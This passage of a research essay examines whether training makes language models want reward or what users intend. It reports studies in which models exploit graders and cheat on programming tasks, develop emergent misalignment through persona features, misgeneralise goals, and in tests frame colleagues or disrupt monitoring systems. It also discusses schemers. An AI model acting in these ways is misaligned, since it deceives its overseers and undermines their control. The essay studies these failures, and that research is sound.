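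This is much better evidence than sycophancy alone that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an aim directed at reward. But it comes from programming tasks with automatic graders, not from human ratings of conversation. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might follow rules of thumb to please users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. Its sycophancy would then be a habit, even if it pursued high scores elsewhere.

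Researchers could run the same kind of test on a chat assistant. One copy would learn that raters reward correcting users' mistakes but that users like agreement. The other would learn the reverse. Nora would then tell both copies that the cable is sound.

| What explains the assistant's answers | Raters reward correction, users like agreement | Raters reward agreement, users like correction |
|---|---|---|
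| Desire for raters' approval | Corrects Nora | Agrees |
| Desire for the user's approval | Agrees | Corrects Nora |
| Desire for Nora to know about the cable | Corrects Nora | Corrects Nora |
| Habit of agreeing | Agrees | Agrees |

If both copies agreed with Nora, the researchers would still need to check that the model could recall its new beliefs when it answered. Højmark and colleagues found that their models often failed to recall the invented facts in some settings. If the answers did follow the raters' supposed preferences, the assistant might still be seeking approval only to avoid further changes to its weights, rather than for its own sake. To tell these apart, researchers could convince it that its ratings no longer affected its training, and see whether it still tried to earn good ones.

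## Whether training can recruit the model's concept of human intent

An assistant might also correct Nora because it wants to give her what she was asking for, rather than because of ratings. To want that, it would need a representation of what people want. Pretraining has probably supplied one, because it helps a model predict what people will say and do.

Later training might give this representation control over the model's own behaviour, much as learning recruits the bird's visual state on Dretske's account. Because of what training rewarded, a network could then come to desire what its designers intended, and it would be false to claim that its desires are directed at reward instead.

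### From representing an intention to acting on it

Suppose the summariser has an internal feature that is active when it reads something the designers would want in the summary. Training could recruit this feature in three steps:

1. The feature is active while the summariser chooses what to write.
2. It makes the summariser more likely to mention the corroded cable, and the summary gets a high score.
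3. The update strengthens the connections through which the feature had this effect.

The first step matters because an update changes a connection in proportion to how active the feature feeding it is, so training doesn't change the connections from a feature that is inactive while the summariser writes. A model could have an excellent concept of intent that becomes active only when somebody asks about intentions, and training on summaries would never recruit it. The second step can start from a connection whose weight is zero, because an update can still strengthen it.

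The feature is something like a belief, since it represents what the designers want. The desire would be the lasting mechanism in the weights that turns such beliefs into summaries that match them. This mechanism would meet Papineau's schema if it had produced what the designers wanted in the past and if doing so had contributed to the high scores. It would resemble the mechanism that turns a request for a flight to Lisbon into a goal, with the concept of intent supplying the rule for which goals to form.

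### Absorbing an objective or pointing to it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes two ways a training objective can enter a network that pursues goals. In the first, called internalisation, training updates change the network's own goal until it matches the objective. In the second, the network learns what the objective is, but only as a belief, and its goal may be something else. Training might then change the goal so that it "points to" what the network knows about the objective.

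Suppose the designers want summaries to open with the worst defect. A summariser that has absorbed this aim prefers to put the worst defect first. A summariser that points to this aim has a more general one, such as doing what the designers want, and works out from its other knowledge that they want the worst defect first. Both write the same summaries as long as the designers don't change their minds.

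Hubinger and colleagues note that such a goal points to the objective used in training, which may not be what the programmers intended. A network could equally point to its knowledge of how the reward model scores answers. So pointing helps the programmers only if training recruits the network's concept of what they intended rather than its concept of what gets a high score.

They think a network that points to an objective doesn't need to store all the details, because it can pick some of them up from its surroundings. But it has to work them out each time, and a ready-made aim is quicker. They think evolution gave people aims like food and company for this reason. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Similarly, a habit of opening with the worst defect takes less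 computation than inferring what a client wants. The saving may be small in a pretrained language model, though, because the model already has to work out what a request means to respond to it.

Hubinger and colleagues also doubted that pointing would arise easily. A network can't point to an objective until it has a model of it, and by then it may have other goals. If it understands that training will change it for scoring badly, it may pursue the objective only to protect those goals. Because it would already score well, training would do little to change what it wants. This argument depends on the goals forming before the network can model the objective. But a language model acquires its concept of intent in pretraining, when it probably has no desires of its own to protect. That makes recruitment more likely than their argument suggests, though a model might still pick up some cruder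 aim early in reinforcement learning, before the concept of intent had gained much control.

### Whatever people intend, or the thing they intended

Suppose the law changes, and the designers now want summaries to open with the cost of repairs. A summariser that wants whatever they intend will switch as soon as it learns this, but one that wants the particular thing they used to intend will keep opening with the worst defect, even if it knows they have changed their minds. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network that has absorbed an objective has no incentive to revise its goal when it learns more about that objective.

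Whether training favours a model that aims at whatever people intend over one with fixed aims depends on how much people's intentions vary. An assistant's users ask for thousands of different things, so no single fixed aim would earn a high reward on all their requests, whereas aiming at whatever the user asks for would. But some of the designers' wishes stay the same. If they wanted honest answers throughout training, a model that wanted to be honest would have earned the same reward as one that wanted to do whatever the designers wished. An assistant could therefore aim at whatever its users intend while also wanting some of the specific things its designers wanted, such as honesty.

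If a network wanted whatever people intend, they could correct it by changing their minds. This might make the aim seem safer, but the network might also try to change people's minds itself. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. In training this keeps the floor clean, but given the chance, the robot would scatter the dust so that it could sweep again. Similarly, a network that wanted to fulfil as many intentions as possible might encourage Nora to ask for easy things. If it instead wanted her to know about the cable, persuading her to lose interest in bridges wouldn't help.

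### How intent and approval compete

A concept of intent also has to compete with a concept of approval. Suppose the summariser has to decide whether to mention some item in a report. Its intent feature is +1 if the designers would want the item mentioned and −1 if they wouldn't, and its approval feature is +1 or −1 depending on what raters would like. The two agree in 94 per cent of cases, as in the record of 1,000 summaries, and the summariser gets a reward for doing what raters like. The logit for mentioning the item is:

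z = a × intent + b × approval

Both connections, a and b, start at 0. Updates always strengthen b, but they strengthen a only when the features agree and weaken it when they disagree. The average update is therefore proportional to 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 for a and 0.94 + 0.06 = 1 for b, so approval's influence grows slightly faster.

That assumes the two features are equally strong. If pretraining has made the intent feature twice as strong, with values of +2 and −2, the push on a doubles to 1.76, and each unit of a also changes the logit twice as much. Intent's influence then grows at a rate of 3.52, compared with 1 for approval. So a well-developed concept can gain control first even if it predicts reward a little less accurately.

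But the disagreements matter more as training goes on. Suppose intent's influence on the logit has reached 3 and approval's has reached 2. When the features agree, the summariser does what the raters like with a probability of σ(5), or 99.3 per cent, which leaves almost nothing to correct. When they disagree, the probability is σ(2 − 3), or 27 per cent. The push from each kind of case is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is this probability. This is 0.0066 when the features agree and 0.197 when they disagree, so the average push on intent is now 0.94 × 0.0066 − 0.06 × 0.197, or about −0.006. Training has begun to weaken intent's influence while still strengthening approval's.

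Only systematic errors have this effect. If raters regularly preferred cheerful summaries, a model could learn to predict this. But if they sometimes clicked on the wrong summary by accident, no feature could predict when, and approval would have no advantage.

It isn't obvious whether intent or approval is the stronger concept in a real model. Pretraining texts are full of people asking for things, but they are also full of reviews, arguments and thank-you letters, from which a model can learn what people approve of. Intent may have an advantage because prompts contain the user's request but seldom mention raters, so the concept of intent is likely to be active when the model chooses its answer.

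### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this competition in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model might have learned to imitate the smaller one's mistakes, since that would have fitted the labels best, or it might have learned to give the right answers, if pretraining had already taught it to recognise them.

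They measured the result by how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

For example, if the weak model scored 60 per cent, and the strong model scored 90 per cent when trained on correct labels and 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model would have recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. Burns and colleagues typically found a recovery of about 0.5 on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. When they added a term to the loss that encouraged confident predictions, GPT-4 recovered nearly 0.8 of the gap.

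The result was much worse for reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues also warned that their set-up might make it too easy to avoid imitation. A large model may not already have a concept of the odd mistakes that a small model makes, but future models will probably have well-developed concepts of how people behave, including their mistakes. This seriously limits the comparison with approval, because it is like testing whether intent gains control in the toy example when the approval feature is weak.

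Theoretical work since then supports parts of this picture. According to *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a strong model without pretraining fails to learn from a weak supervisor. Pretraining gives it a starting point from which its gradients can overcome the supervisor's systematic bias, and tests on hundreds of language-model checkpoints fit this explanation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the strong model does worse if the supervisor is poor, and that too much training makes it fit the supervisor's errors, as happened with intent in the toy example.

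Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, later returned to human preferences between chatbot answers, using two small open models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which recovered 0.97 within five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93, used no labels to find a direction in the stronger model's activations that separated right answers from wrong ones. It then gave more weight to the weak labels that agreed with this direction. So the stronger model represented something useful about which answers people prefer, even though ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels had made poor use of it.

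The figure of 0.97 may be somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the other methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect they hadn't found the best way to elicit them.

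In these experiments, training on faulty labels sometimes brought out a concept that fits the truth better than the labels do. The experiments tested how a model labels things, so they don't show what it would aim at if it were choosing actions.

### Evidence that fine-tuning reuses old features

Studies of harmful behaviour give more direct evidence about what training recruits. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single area, such as car maintenance. The model then behaved badly in unrelated areas too. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. This spread of bad behaviour beyond the area of training is called emergent misalignment.

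To find out why it happened, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that had become more active after the fine-tuning. In ordinary text, one of these features responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

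Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model many personas, or characters that it can represent and speak as. A persona that gives bad advice makes the bad advice in the training examples more probable, which lowers the loss, so fine-tuning amplifies that persona. But the persona also does other bad things, and the model starts doing those too. This is close to the three steps of recruitment, except that here training made an existing feature more active instead of strengthening its connections. Either change could give a concept more control.

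Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment when Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Because a score carries far less information than a set of written answers, the researchers suggest that the training may have drawn on something already present in the model. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

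The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the models' answers showed no misalignment at that level. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for computer code. After further training on just 120 examples of secure code, a model that had learned to write insecure code gave almost no malicious answers. If concepts of intent behave like this feature, a modest amount of training could recruit them, and a modest amount more, on different data, could undo the effect.

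Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for texts that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial instructions and responses based on the same content did. One would expect this if training on a story exercises the model's concept of a villain, while training on a villain's responses connects that concept to the model's own answers. The artificial examples may also have differed from the stories in other ways, such as being more uniform, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

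None of these experiments looked for a concept of intent. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a more general theory that would apply to one. On their account, training a model to give a certain response makes it more like a character who would give that response. Training on helpful answers therefore selects and refines a helpful character, the Assistant. They expect training to reuse characters from pretraining because it is easier to modify something that works than to start again, just as evolution adapted the bones of one ancestral forelimb for many different animals. They cite a study that found a direction in models' activations corresponding to how much a model behaves like an assistant. This direction was already present after pretraining, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

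Helpful characters usually care about what other people want. So by selecting one, training could recruit the concept of intent along with the habit of acting on it, without having to build the connection from nothing. On a historical theory, the character's wish to help begins as something the model represents in order to predict text. If training then rewards the model for the help it gives when acting as that character, the same state can acquire a new function, which is to get people what they want. That is probably the best case for thinking that ordinary training recruits the concept of intent. (It also fits the finding that training on insecure code does little general harm if the prompt asks for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting.)

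Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. They note that existing tools may be better at finding features that date from pretraining, which may make those features look more important than they are. This concern applies to Wang and colleagues' tool, because they trained it on pretraining data. A model might also have aims that belong to none of the characters it plays. Suppose engineers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch to a different character whenever a user seems bored. The model as a whole would tend to keep users engaged even if none of its characters cared about engagement. Approval could work the same way. Each character might sincerely try to do what the user intends, while a simple mechanism chose whichever character people liked best.

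One of their experiments suggests that training does affect more than what the Assistant says. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between an easy probability question and a harmful request. When heads meant the probability question, the model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, it favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it came from usually gave each side about 50 per cent. The user was supposed to be reporting the toss, so the Assistant's preference seems to have affected what the model wrote for the user.

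### Cheating with knowledge of what the user wants

Models still exploit faults in the scoring of their tasks, which is puzzling if ordinary training has recruited the concept of intent. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on a second set, where it could see the whole scoring function. In one case, METR asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its actions did fit.

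METR also changed the wording of one task to make the user's wishes clearer, and ran the model 20 times with each version. Telling the model to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said it was helping scientists with research that would have real consequences, though METR thinks the model could probably tell this situation was contrived. People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

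Models still cheat, and METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. METR mainly tested what the model could do, and didn't report asking it whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model went beyond the user's intent in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

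METR attributes the 2025 results to its tasks being more like the ones on which developers train models to get high scores than the situations in which they train models to follow instructions. The models earned no reward for their scores in METR's tests, so any tendency to chase those scores must have come from earlier training.

### An unrecruited concept or a weaker desire

When a model cheats and then tells METR that the user wouldn't have wanted it to, one possible explanation is that its concept of intent became active only when METR asked. That would explain the answers, but not why telling the model beforehand to solve the task as intended made so little difference, since this instruction should have activated the concept while the model was choosing a plan.

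Or the concept might have been active without affecting the choice. The model would then have represented the user's goal without adopting it, as a chess player does with her opponent's goal. The instructions had a negligible effect, which supports this interpretation.

Another possibility is that the model wanted to do what the user intended but wanted a high score more. The small effect of the instructions doesn't rule this out. Suppose the desire for a high score adds 5 to the logit for cheating and the desire to do what the user intended subtracts 3. The model would then cheat with probability σ(2), or 88 per cent. An instruction that strengthened the second desire from 3 to 3.5 would lower this to σ(1.5), or 82 per cent. In 20 runs, the model would cheat about 16 times instead of about 18, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Højmark and colleagues' work on o3 provides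 some independent evidence for a competing aim, because late in training the model's beliefs about what a grader rewarded had a large effect on what it did.

In the cases where o3 said that its actions did fit the user's intention, it may have misunderstood the task or taken it as a puzzle in which unusual solutions were welcome. These cases don't show that the model lacked a desire to do what the user wanted, because it may have been mistaken about what that was.

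Overall, it seems a slightly better explanation that models do want to do what the user intended, but a stronger desire outweighs this one. Models do what users ask in most ordinary work and adjust to requests they have never seen before, which would be surprising if the concept of intent had no control over their behaviour. But training may have recruited the concept only in some situations. A model could use it to decide how to answer a question about bridges, but rely on something else when it recognised a scored programming task. The desire to do what the user intended would then be absent from those tasks rather than outweighed.

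Researchers could try to settle this by finding a feature that represents the user's intention and changing its strength while the model chooses a plan, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona. If strengthening the feature slightly made cheating slightly rarer, the feature would already influence the choice somewhat. If it changed only what the model said when asked about the user's wishes, the concept would probably be unconnected to the choice. Researchers would have to keep the feature within its ordinary range, because a large enough change might affect the model's behaviour through connections that normally do nothing.

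## Whether training history predicts behaviour in new situations

If training leads a model to act on its concept of intent only in some kinds of task, the model may follow its users' wishes in everyday work but disregard them in a task unlike any it trained on. A network that wants the intended outcome and one that wants a high score can behave alike throughout training, so the difference may appear only in these "off-distribution" situations.

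A historical theory of content determines what a state is for, but this doesn't automatically predict what a network will do in a new situation, because a state can be for something it no longer brings about. Joe's pineal gland is for secreting melatonin, but a prediction of his melatonin level based on that fact would be wrong. Similarly, even if the frog's signal is for food, we can't predict whether the frog will snap at a bead without knowing what triggers the signal.

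As the example of the summariser's chance duplicate showed, anyone who fully understood a network's weights could predict its behaviour without knowing its history. Nobody understands a large model's weights that well. Its training history is evidence about what they contain, and the practical question is how good that evidence is.

For a historical account to predict behaviour, researchers would have to identify from the training record which effect the network is aiming at, and the network would have to pursue that effect even when producing it no longer produces the others. If they see the result first and then assign whatever content fits, they have only described the result. Papineau's rule carries this risk because it uses how behaviour changes with beliefs to choose among the candidate contents. Still, a content assigned after one test could predict the results of the next.

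### Moving the coin

A policy may score well in training for reasons unrelated to the goal its designers were rewarding. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

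They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but it appears to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which developers give a model a goal that imperfectly captures the one they intended. CoinRun rewarded the agent for exactly what the designers wanted, so a more accurate reward would not have helped.

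Counting coins can hide the failure, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the standard agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Another agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time after first exploring 50 of the test levels and saving images. It received no information about reward while exploring, so its behaviour improved without any addition to its history of reward.

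Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and that more variety helped further. Suppose the coin has moved in 20 of 1,000 training levels. An agent that always runs to the end might still hit the coin by luck in 11 of those 20, so it would collect 991 coins, less than 1 per cent fewer than a coin-seeker's 1,000. But an agent that already succeeds on the other 980 levels has little else to improve, which may be why so few levels are enough to change its behaviour.

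*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one are rare enough, ordinary training can still end with an agent that pursues the wrong one. If the coin had moved in only one level in 10,000, an agent that ignored it would lose at most 0.01 per cent of the available reward, and trained agents usually fall short of the maximum by more than that. The paper proposes minimising the agent's worst-case regret instead, so that rare levels matter as much as common ones. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there.

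Agents also need more variety in some games than in others. In a replication of CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

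### What the historical theories predict about the coin

In the original training, the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, and arriving at the end wall earned nothing by itself. So a theory on which an agent wants whatever effect produced its reward implies that this agent wants the coin. That predicts the wrong behaviour, because the agent runs past coins in plain view.

Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them at any stage. A defender could say that the agent wants the coin but believes that coins are always at the end. This would be more convincing if seeing a coin elsewhere had some influence on the agent.

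Neander's rule predicts the behaviour better. It picks the effect that a circuit produces most directly, which here is probably moving right, and an agent whose function is to move right will go past the coin. Dretske's account of learning gives a similar result. Running right always worked in training, so the agent could succeed without an indicator of coins controlling its moves. Both accounts predict the behaviour only because they are based on what the agent was responding to as well as what earned the reward.

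The same reward history can give two parts of a system different apparent aims. The agent's critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor, which chooses the agent's actions, went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. If Pober is right that desires are predictions of reward, the agent wanted to be at the wall even though it kept moving past it.

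In another maze, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training, so the record of rewards gives no reason to expect a preference for colour. That preference presumably came from the network's design or the way it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, or that they can achieve more often. In a third game, the researchers rewarded the agent for opening chests, which requires keys, and trained it with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

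### A language model with two policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a similar failure in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of 375 multiple-choice questions and wrote answers in the voices of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. After supervised fine-tuning on the resulting 1,500 transcripts, the model answered as each character about half the time.

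The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions were identical. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect.

Their explanation treats the model as a mixture of policies, each with a weight wᵢ and an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. If r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture, reinforcement learning pushes the logit of each weight by:

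wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, and Alice earns 0.6 on label A while Bob earns 0. The average is 0.3, so Alice is 0.3 above it and Bob is 0.3 below it. The push on Alice's weight is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the push on Bob's is 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15. What Alice does under label B doesn't affect this calculation.

We can add a third character, Carol, who answers correctly under both labels, as the designers would like. The starting weights are 0.5 for Alice, 0.3 for Carol and 0.2 for Bob. Alice and Carol both earn 0.6, so the average is 0.48, and the pushes are +0.06 on Alice, +0.036 on Carol and −0.096 on Bob. Alice's lead over Carol grows even though their rewards are the same. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this holds in general for policies that tie for the highest reward. In such a case, the model's state before reinforcement learning determines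 how it will behave in new situations.

A historical theory can correctly classify Alice's refusals as a side effect in reinforcement learning, like the sentence beginning "Overall", because they never helped to earn a reward there. But somebody who knew only which answers earned rewards would have expected practice under label A to help under label B. Predicting the refusals requires knowing about the earlier fine-tuning.

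The researchers deliberately put the two characters into the model, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like this. But they found the same pattern with other models, and when the characters reasoned in different languages instead of announcing their names. In another version, with tasks dated from 2024 to 2027, the model still underperformed on tasks from 2026 after training on those from 2025, and then training on 2026 tasks didn't improve its performance on those from 2027.

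### Three forecasts

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by one of them, describes training as keeping the "cognitive patterns" whose behaviour gets them selected. Several motivations would survive this selection about equally well. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer has a long-term goal and seeks high scores so that it will be deployed and gain power to pursue that goal. A kludge is a bundle of narrower aims, such as flattering users, that happened to work in training.

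The table applies these to the summariser. All three write high-scoring summaries in training.

| Motivation | If it believes that nobody will score the summary | If it gains access to the scoring software |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker that wants a high score | Has no reason to take trouble | Raises its own score |
| Schemer | Works well only if that will bring it influence | Tampers only if that serves its long-term goal |
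| Kludge | Pads and flatters as before | Probably ignores the software |

The model is therefore more useful for listing possible motivations than for choosing among them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as the usual version, in which an AI wants high reward on its current task. The later post also concedes that the model leaves out reflection, which may be the main source of an AI's motivations.

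Schemers are hard to fit into Papineau's schema. A schemer might want to control a power station in ten years' time. That desire may have raised the schemer's scores by giving it a reason to do well, but no desire of this type has ever brought about control of a power station, so the schema can't count it as a basic desire. A defender of the schema would have to treat the desire as a new combination of older concepts, and so give up predicting it from what training rewarded.

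Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and that a network need not come to want reward. He quotes the essay in a comment on *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, where he compares reward to a chisel that carves circuits into the policy. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, he would expect it to keep putting rubbish in bins rather than look for the button that delivers the reward. CoinRun fits this well, since the agent kept doing what had worked.

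Turner's argument doesn't show that networks never want reward. If a network was thinking about its grader when it produced a high-scoring answer, the update may reinforce that thinking too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used opposite sets of invented documents to test two copies of a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its scoring. On one feature of programming style, the copies differed by 86 percentage points in the direction the grader favoured, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Reward can therefore become something like a goal, depending on what the network was computing when it earned the reward.

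Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claimed in 2025 that trained systems come to want something other than what they were trained for. A common argument for this, which Yudkowsky was making by 2016, is an analogy with evolution. As Langosco and colleagues put it, evolution optimised people for genetic fitness, but people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

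On Papineau's theory, this example is less of a mismatch than it appears. Selection favoured a chain of effects that included getting food, so the theory predicts a desire for food. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a creature need not want the last effect in such a chain. But they don't identify what it will want instead, and the CoinRun experiments suggest that designers can sometimes correct a mismatch with a few well-chosen training levels. That was easy because the researchers knew which two goals to separate, whereas a large language model may have many goals to separate and nobody has a full list of them.

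### Similar rewards with different results

A historical account is harder to apply when training rewards much the same behaviour but the resulting models differ. In 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, the researchers told models about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or through invented documents. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheating worked. The models learned to cheat, and they also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming.

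Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in 2026 with open models. One way to cheat was to end the program with a success signal before the tests ran. When the prompt described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most settings. When information about the tricks came only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

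The effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. Two training runs of the smaller Olmo model with the documents differed only in their random seed, which determines chance details such as which answers the model samples. In a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, the model from the first run misbehaved 65 per cent of the time and the model from the second 39 per cent. In a test of whether it would disrupt a monitoring system, the rates were 4 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second. Averaged over all the tests, they were 12.8 and 10.0 per cent. Some of the misbehaviour didn't come from reward, since two of the four models were already behaving noticeably worse after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning began.

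The researchers also compared runs with and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the models often reasoned as though solving the problem honestly and then cheated. The larger Olmo model misbehaved less in other tests when it had learned to cheat this way, perhaps because it had memorised the tricks rather than learned to look for them. The pattern is uncertain because the smaller model did not show it, misbehaving at an average rate of 4.0 per cent without the penalty and 4.3 per cent with it.

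*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks when these could raise its score. But it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or to get reward beyond the current task.

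"Training rewarded the model for cheating" is therefore true of models that misbehave widely, models that misbehave only in some situations, and a model that pursues high scores. That description is too coarse to predict which of these will result. The experiments also differed in their models and data, so they don't show that reward alone could lead to all three.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the answers

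Other experiments keep the training answers the same and change only the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training data and left it out of the test, the model replied in English, often still in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it replied in Spanish without them.

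They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model less. The earlier formula for the size of an update shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word a probability p of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The update is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The probability is high with the instruction mostly because the model could already produce Spanish on request.

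The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues tested it on training data showing insecure code, reward hacking, or harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each kind of data normally causes some broad misbehaviour. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced that misbehaviour for all three, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction's meaning mattered, because a similarly worded one that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect. In a separate test, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

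Inoculation doesn't fully remove the behaviour. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour, even though its training had used a different instruction. When Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation during reinforcement learning, the results were unclear, and the models with the highest rates of misbehaviour on two tests had received inoculation prompts.

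*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes roughly the opposite procedure. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so that a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. A prompt encouraged the model to do this, and it did so 28 per cent of the time. They discarded every such answer, then fine-tuned the model on only the honest ones, without the encouraging prompt.

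The fine-tuned model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest answers with the prompt left unchanged made it cheat less, as one would expect. Training on only honest answers with the prompt removed produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that all cheated.

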